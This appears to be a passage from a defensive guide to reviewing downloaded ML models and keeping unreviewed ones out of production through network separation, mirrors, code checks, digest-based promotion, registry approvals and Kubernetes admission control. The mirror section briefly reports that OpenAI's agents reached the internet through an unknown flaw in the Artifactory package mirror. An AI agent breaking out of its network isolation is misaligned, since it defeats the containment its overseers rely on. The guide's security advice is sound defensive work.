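| Request | ETSI: document the need and the risks; NIST: keep the reason for choosing the model | How much detail is enough |
| Quarantine | NSA: inspect models in a separate zone | How to isolate the zone |
| Identity and signature | NIST: verify integrity and provenance | What to do with an unsigned model |
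| Scans | NSA: use approved AI scanners, if available | Which scanners, and how to treat a missing result |
| Conversion | NCSC-NZ: use weights-only formats where possible | Whether to convert or reject other formats |
| Isolated load | NSA: run models in hardened containers or virtual machines | Whether to block all network access |
| Licence | Sotiropoulos: document the licence | Whether the terms allow the planned use |
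| Tests | ETSI: re-run evaluations on models before using them | Which tests, and what score is a pass |
| Record | NCSC-NZ: keep a registry of verified, tested and approved versions | Who approves, and when approval expires |

The guidance is least consistent about updates. ETSI recommends new security tests after "major" updates. NIST's discussion draft *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026) proposes scans at deployment, after "significant" changes and at intervals each organisation sets. Mir2k's malicious template change might not have counted as major or significant, since it didn't change the weights. The NIST draft warns that minor configuration changes can greatly alter a model's behaviour, which is a good reason not to use the size of a change to decide whether to retest.

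NSA and its partners are stricter and recommend a full evaluation whenever an organisation moves to a different version. NCSC-NZ also calls for verifying and testing each new version. It seems sensible to follow the stricter rule and use matching digests as evidence that a particular check doesn't need repeating.

Two organisations could follow the same guidance and carry out very different reviews, though some vagueness is reasonable because the same documents have to suit hospitals, banks and small software firms. Parts of the guidance also assume a cooperative supplier. The NSA document tells organisations to require a threat model (an analysis of likely attacks) from the system's main developer, but an anonymous uploader is unlikely to provide one.

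NIST may provide more detail in a full draft of its overlay, which it planned to release for public comment by June 2026. Its project page, updated on 20 October, listed only an earlier concept paper and the January outline. Readers can search for the draft under its new title, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, which follows a US executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use.

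### Does review slow research too much?

Researchers often try many models and keep very few. Suppose a team tests 40 models in three months and chooses two, and each review takes half a day. Reviewing all 40 would take 20 working days, while reviewing only the two it chose would take one. If every experiment had to wait for a full review, some researchers would probably download models on personal machines instead, where nobody else could see what they were running.

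Research notebooks can have looser rules if they are isolated. A researcher could try any model that passes an automatic scan, using a temporary machine that holds no production passwords or sensitive data. The machine could download from the hub through a proxy but not upload anything. A malicious model might still destroy a few hours of work, but it would have access to little worth stealing.

ETSI's standard isn't designed for academics who build and test systems they will never deploy. A company's research team can't assume the standard doesn't apply to its work, because its experiments may become products. The standard requires separate environments for developing and tuning models.

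Isolation can also make it harder for researchers to evaluate models. A fraud model may perform well on synthetic transactions and badly on real ones, so a team without real data could choose the wrong model. Sotiropoulos suggests using anonymised or synthetic data for development, which will be good enough for some tasks. If a team needs sensitive data to choose between two shortlisted models, both should pass the security steps first.

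Researchers may also train a downloaded model further before they ask to use it. The review then has to cover both the new model and the original, whose flaws may carry over.

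## Keeping unreviewed models out of production

A review helps only if production systems load the reviewed model. An unreviewed model can easily get in by accident, for example when a developer copies working code from a notebook. Organisations therefore need technical controls that work even when people forget the rules.

### Five routes into production

| Route | How it happens | Why people miss it |
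|---|---|---|
| Hub name left in code | A developer copies a notebook's `from_pretrained` call into a service | It looks like any other function call |
| Download at start-up | A server's settings contain a hub address, and the server fetches the model each time it starts | The model isn't in the code or container that people checked |
| Weights baked into a container | A build script downloads the model and stores it in the container image | The image may have a valid signature although nobody reviewed the model inside |
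| A dependency's own model | A library downloads a default model the first time somebody uses it | The organisation's own code never mentions the model |
| Copied cache | Somebody copies a cache folder from a research machine to a production server | Nothing contacts the hub, so download logs show nothing |

### Flagged models in public code

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) measured how far risky models spread through public software by searching GitHub for the exact names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's scans had flagged by January 2026. The search found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in public code.

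| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Parents of other models | 136 | 419 derivatives |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 | 1,239 hosted applications |

One model can spread by several of these routes. A sentiment classifier from the account `lxyuan` appeared in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces, and five repositories published container images that included it. It also had 24 derivatives, only four of which had switched to safetensors.

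These figures measure possible exposure, not attacks. A scanner's flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious, and the most frequently mentioned model was one of Hugging Face's own test models. Code can also name a model without ever loading it. Above all, public code is not a sample of company production systems. Companies may use private registries and stricter rules, so the 22.1% doesn't measure how many of them run flagged models.

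The researchers then looked for recurring patterns in how programs use these models. They analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files, and found no recurring pattern that contained a provenance check, such as comparing a digest. They kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each software framework, so they could have missed an unusual project with its own check, and they would also have missed checks in a separate deployment system. Still, if such checks were common in application code, some would probably have appeared.

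The study also counted 533 places where code loaded, without a safeguard, a model flagged for unsafe saved files. That number may be too high for up-to-date software, because some of these calls left out PyTorch's `weights_only` setting, which recent versions turn on by default.

### Separate networks and credentials

Production servers shouldn't be able to reach public hubs or research storage. This blocks downloads at start-up, including those by dependencies. It doesn't stop servers from loading a model that is already in a container image or a copied cache.

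Separate credentials help keep unreviewed models out of production. A researcher's account should not be able to write to production storage, change production settings or start production software. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* gives the example of granting data scientists read-only access to production models.

On Amazon's cloud, one team can train models in one account while another deploys them from a second account. The sample code in AWS's *Deploy a Model from the Registry with Python* shows how to connect the two, but its policies give the second account full access to the storage and container repository. An organisation that copies this code should make that access read-only, because the deployment team does not need to change the original files.

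### A mirror as the only route to hubs

Researchers still need new models, and they can get them through a mirror, an internal server that fetches files from a hub, keeps copies and passes them to other machines. If the firewall blocks every other route to the hub, the mirror's logs show who fetched which revision and when. The mirror can also block models the organisation has banned.

A setting can direct programs to the mirror, but code can change that setting, so the firewall also has to block direct connections to public hubs. Production servers don't need the mirror, since they should load only from a separate store of approved models.

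A mirror copies malicious files along with harmless ones, so its contents still need review. The mirror also needs patching, because it connects to both the internet and internal machines. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the JFrog software OpenAI used as its package mirror, and that JFrog has since fixed the flaw. Willison (2026) points out that the release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. An organisation should install the mirror's security updates quickly, limit its outgoing connections to the hubs it needs and keep production passwords off it.

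### Code checks

An automatic check can scan every proposed code change for hub names, model loads without a commit identifier, and risky settings such as `trust_remote_code=True`, so that developers can fix problems before anything depends on the model.

A simple text search will miss some cases. The four patterns that Nguyen and colleagues found show what a better check has to follow.

| Pattern | Example | What the check has to do |
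|---|---|---|
| Direct use | The model's name is inside the loading call | Search for the call |
| Local variable | The code stores the name first and loads the model a few lines later | Follow the variable |
| Separate function | A helper function downloads the file and passes its location to a loader | Follow the value between functions |
| Conditional load | The program downloads the model only if no saved copy exists | Recognise that the condition isn't a security check |

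Different frameworks often rely on the same few download functions, such as `hf_hub_download` and `snapshot_download`. A check for these functions will therefore catch code written for many frameworks.

Model names may also appear outside the code. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied 401 open-source projects that used downloaded models for their main functions. Developers had scattered the names across source code, settings files and README pages, and often didn't specify versions. More than half of the projects used several models, so a search that stops at the first name can miss others.

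The organisation can find models that dependencies fetch by running the software's tests with an empty cache and no internet access. A library that needs an undeclared model will fail, provided the tests use the feature that needs it.

### Promotion by digest

Promotion moves a reviewed model into the store that production is allowed to load from. The promotion request should identify the model by its digest, because someone can reassign a name or version label to different files. For a model with many files, this can be the digest of the signed list of file digests.

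A promotion service recomputes the digests, verifies the signed review record and copies the files to the production store. Only this service can write to that store. If the service packages the model as a container image, the image has a new digest, so the service has to sign a statement linking that digest to the approved files.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that allows, quarantines or blocks a model. The gate quarantines a model without enough evidence and records what is missing and how to fix it. This seems more useful than a plain refusal, because the team learns what to do next. However, this is a position paper and doesn't report how well the gate works in practice.

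### When an approval state is only a label

Many organisations already record approvals in a registry product. Whether this keeps unreviewed models out of production depends on who can change the record and whether the deployment system checks it.

MLflow, an open-source system for managing models, lets users mark model versions with tags and aliases. A tag is text attached to a version, such as `validation_status: approved`, and an alias is a name, such as `champion`, that can be moved between versions. In MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows*, one line of code sets the approval tag, and another loads a version by its number without checking the tag. The tag therefore doesn't stop unapproved versions from being loaded unless the organisation adds its own check.

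If somebody moves the alias `champion` to a new version, a program that loads `champion` gets that version the next time it runs. MLflow's promotion example also selects the model by an alias, `candidate`. Someone could move this alias between the review and the copy, so the promotion service should use the exact version and compare digests.

An organisation can use MLflow to enforce a boundary between development and production by creating separate models for each and limiting who can write to them. According to MLflow, role-based access control depends on the system behind the registry, so a team running its own server has to check that its access controls work.

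Databricks, a data platform whose Unity Catalog includes a hosted version of MLflow's registry, can run a deployment job for each new model version. According to Databricks' *MLflow 3 deployment jobs*, the job stops at an approval step until somebody sets a tag to "Approved". Governed tags can limit who may set it and can require an approver other than the model's owner. The tag controls this job, but someone with enough access may still be able to deploy the model another way.

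Databricks labels the approval feature experimental. It also warns that the job runs with the model owner's credentials, so anyone allowed to add a version can run code with the owner's permissions. An organisation should give the job a separate account with very few permissions.

Amazon SageMaker, a cloud service for building and running models, marks model versions as pending, approved or rejected. According to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*, approving a version starts its deployment if the team uses one of Amazon's project templates. Changing an approved version to rejected makes the template deploy the latest version that is still approved. Teams that don't use a template have to build this automation themselves.

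SageMaker also has lifecycle stages, such as development and production. AWS says administrators can use access policies to stop a data scientist from moving a model to the production stage. This restriction controls which models are deployed, provided production systems accept only models at that stage.

| System | Approval record | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| MLflow | Tag or alias | Write permissions on a separate production model, and a check before loading |
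| Databricks | Tag read by a deployment job | Governed tags, with no other way to deploy |
| SageMaker | Approval status and lifecycle stage | Access policies and a deployment system that checks the status |

The quickest test is to register a harmless model, leave it unapproved and try to deploy it from an ordinary user's account. The test should cover the company's normal deployment tool and any direct method the user can reach. If either works, the approval requirement isn't enforced for that route.

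### The rule for starting a service

Admission control applies the rule just before software starts, whatever happened earlier. In pseudocode, the rule could be:

```text
may_start(service):
    if the service has no model list: refuse
    for each model in the list:
        if the model has no digest: refuse
        find the approval for that digest
        if there is no approval: refuse
        if the registry's signature on it is invalid: refuse
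        if the approval does not cover this service: refuse
        if the digest is on the revocation list: refuse
        if the approval has expired:
            if this is a new service or the grace period is over: refuse
    if any check did not finish: refuse
    allow
```

A service that uses no models must provide an empty list. Somebody could provide an empty list for a service that does use models, so the organisation should also search container images for model files at build time. The network block stops the service from downloading a model later.

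The grace period lets an existing service replace a crashed copy or add copies when traffic rises. Without it, an approval that expired overnight could cause a failure the next morning. A revoked model gets no grace period.

Refusing a model when its check doesn't finish prevents an attacker from getting it through by disabling the approval server. But a failure of that server can then stop services from starting, so it needs a backup, and staff need to know how to restore it.

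Kubernetes admission control can keep unreviewed models out of production only if it can tell which files will arrive. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* examines this problem in KServe, a platform for running models. KServe often downloads a model after Kubernetes has already admitted the pod, the group of containers that will run it. Even if an admission check finds an approved model at the given address, somebody can replace the files before the download.

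A safer method is to package the model as a container image and attach it to the pod as a read-only volume. The pod's description then contains the image's digest, and Kubernetes fetches exactly that image. Mounting images as volumes became a stable feature in Kubernetes 1.36, but existing signature-checking tools still need extra configuration to read the image references for these volumes.

This method can also start additional copies of a service much faster. In a test with 140 GB of files, another copy started in 11.7 seconds on a server that already had the model image, compared with 40.7 minutes when the service downloaded everything again. The first start, however, took about twice as long as an ordinary download. The test used one server and a tiny working model padded with random data, so it didn't include the time a large language model needs to load into a GPU.

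If a service must still download models at start-up, the program that fetches the model should check its digest before the service can use it. The same study proposes this for KServe, whose developers were still reviewing the design in July 2026. Computing the digest during a 140 GB download added less than 0.1% to the time, while computing it afterwards added 53% because the computer had to read all the files again.

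The proposal has two modes. "Enforce" stops the service if a check fails, while "warn" starts it and records the problem. Starting in warn mode helps an organisation find services that need fixing, but it doesn't protect them. Each team should have a date for switching to enforcement, and only central administrators should be able to switch back.

### Sigstore's tools for Kubernetes

Sigstore's policy-controller verifies signatures on container images at admission. Kubernetes (2023) recommends such tools for production because manual checks are suitable only for testing.

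A second tool, the model validation operator, checks the model files themselves. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes how it works:

1. The service's owner adds a validation label to the pod.
2. When Kubernetes creates the pod, the operator adds a small program that runs before the main software.
3. That program finds the model, its signature and the expected signer.
4. If verification succeeds, the main software starts. If it fails, the pod doesn't start.

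If the owner forgets the label, the operator doesn't check the model. Adding the label later has no effect until Kubernetes recreates the pod. The organisation therefore needs another policy that refuses unlabelled pods. DevConf.CZ's *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026), a conference talk, combines the operator with Kyverno, a tool for enforcing rules on Kubernetes, to block services that refer to unsigned models.

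The operator should check for the organisation's own approval signature, not the publisher's. That signature can remain valid after the approval expires or is revoked, and an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older signed model. The separate admission rule is therefore still needed to check the exact digest, purpose, expiry date and revocation list.

The verification program also doesn't run again if the main software restarts without Kubernetes replacing the whole pod. Another program in the pod could have changed the files since the check, so the model's storage should be read-only for everything that runs after verification.

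Sigstore described the operator as alpha software, and its first version checked only models on attached storage. The operator may have improved since, and Red Hat now lists it in its product catalogue. Sigstore plans to connect it to policy-controller so that Kubernetes can reject a bad model before admitting the pod. Until then, an organisation should test the combination with an unsigned model, an altered model and a pod without the label.

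### One model from notebook to production

The illustrative repair-report summariser from the completed review record, `example-org/repair-summary-3b`, starts in a research notebook, where an engineer tries a copy from the mirror on sample reports. The engineer then requests a review, and the organisation approves the model on 16 November 2026.

The promotion service checks the approved files, packages them and signs a statement that links the package's digest to the review. The engineer replaces the hub name in the code with a local folder, `/models/repair-summary`, and puts the digest in the service's settings. Admission control finds an approval that covers this service and lasts until 16 May 2027, so the service starts.

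Suppose the engineer skips the review and copies the notebook code straight into a service. The table shows how each control would block the unreviewed model, and how the model might still reach production.

| Control | What stops the unreviewed model | How it might still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks and credentials | The production server can't reach the hub, and the engineer can't copy a cache to it | The engineer moves the download into a container build |
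| Mirror | The build server may fetch only approved models | Somebody has given the build server a researcher's access |
| Code check | The check finds the hub name in the build script | The name is in a settings file that the check doesn't read |
| Promotion | The package's digest has no signed approval, so the service won't copy it | An administrator copies the package by hand |
| Admission control | The missing approval stops the service from starting | The administrator uses an old group of servers without admission control |

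A model would have to get past all five controls in this example, but the last control could fail if one group of servers were forgotten. An organisation therefore also has to check which models are running.

### Emergency exceptions

Sometimes a review can't finish in time. A company might discover that a running model leaks customer data and need a replacement the same night. An emergency exception can let the company use a particular model for a short period without turning off admission control for everything else.

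The exception should be a signed record with these entries:

- the model's digest and the one service that may use it
- the reason, the owner and two approvers
- the review steps that nobody has completed
- extra restrictions, such as no access to customer records
- an expiry date, perhaps 72 hours later

The automatic scans and a short test load of the model in isolation should normally still happen, because they may take only minutes. The remaining steps can follow while the exception is valid.

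Admission control checks a service only when it starts, so it misses exceptions that expire while the service is running. A scheduled job has to warn the owner before an exception expires, then replace the model if nobody has completed the review by that date. Emergency exceptions should have no grace period. If teams keep renewing them, the organisation should find out whether its reviews are too slow or people are avoiding review.

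### An inventory of running models

An inventory needs one entry for each model in each running service, with its digest, approval number, expiry date, owner and location. A list of approved models can't replace it, because it doesn't show which models are running.

The most reliable source for a model inventory is the software that loads the models, which can record a digest each time. The organisation can add information from Kubernetes and cloud accounts, and search servers for files with extensions such as `.safetensors` and `.gguf`. Unexpected GPU use can also reveal a forgotten service. If nobody can identify a model, it should stay in the inventory as "unknown".

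Searching code is a useful extra check on which models a project uses, but it is a poor main source because the code may not show which model a setting selects when the program runs. Only 21.2% of the projects that Yasmin and colleagues studied documented their models outside the code.

### Revoking an approval

An organisation may have to withdraw its approval of a model because the model turns out to be malicious, its licence changes or it performs badly. Deleting the registry entry doesn't remove the copies already on servers.

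The registry should first add the digest to the revocation list, which stops new copies from starting. Staff can then use the inventory to find running copies and replace them. A malicious model also calls for the full recall procedure, while a licence problem usually allows a more orderly replacement.

Each important service should have an earlier approved model ready. SageMaker's templates can switch to the latest approved version automatically, but that version's approval should still be valid under the organisation's own rules. An earlier version may also have the same flaw as the new one.

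An organisation can practise withdrawing a model by approving a harmless test model, starting several copies and then revoking the approval. The time from revocation until the last copy stops is a better guide to the organisation's readiness than a written procedure.

### Measuring coverage

The inventory makes it possible to measure how much of production has passed a review:

coverage = running models whose digest matches a valid approval ÷ all running models

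If 180 of 240 running models have a matching approval, coverage is 75%. The other 60 need different responses because some may have expired approvals, some may have changed since they were reviewed, and others may never have been reviewed.

The total should include previously unknown models. If a search finds another 40 running models without approvals, coverage falls to 180 ÷ 280, or about 64%, even though security hasn't worsened. An organisation that has just started looking should expect this drop and shouldn't punish the team that reports the missing models.

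An organisation should usually count each model once per service, however many copies are running. Otherwise, 100 copies of an approved model in one busy service could obscure unreviewed models in many small services. The organisation should also report high-risk models separately, since one unreviewed agent with command-line access can pose more risk than 20 unreviewed models that sort news articles.

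A much weaker test is whether the organisation uses an approval system at all. Prowler, a cloud security tool, has an audit check that passes if SageMaker's registry contains at least one approved model. A company running 240 models could pass with only one of them approved, or about 0.4%.
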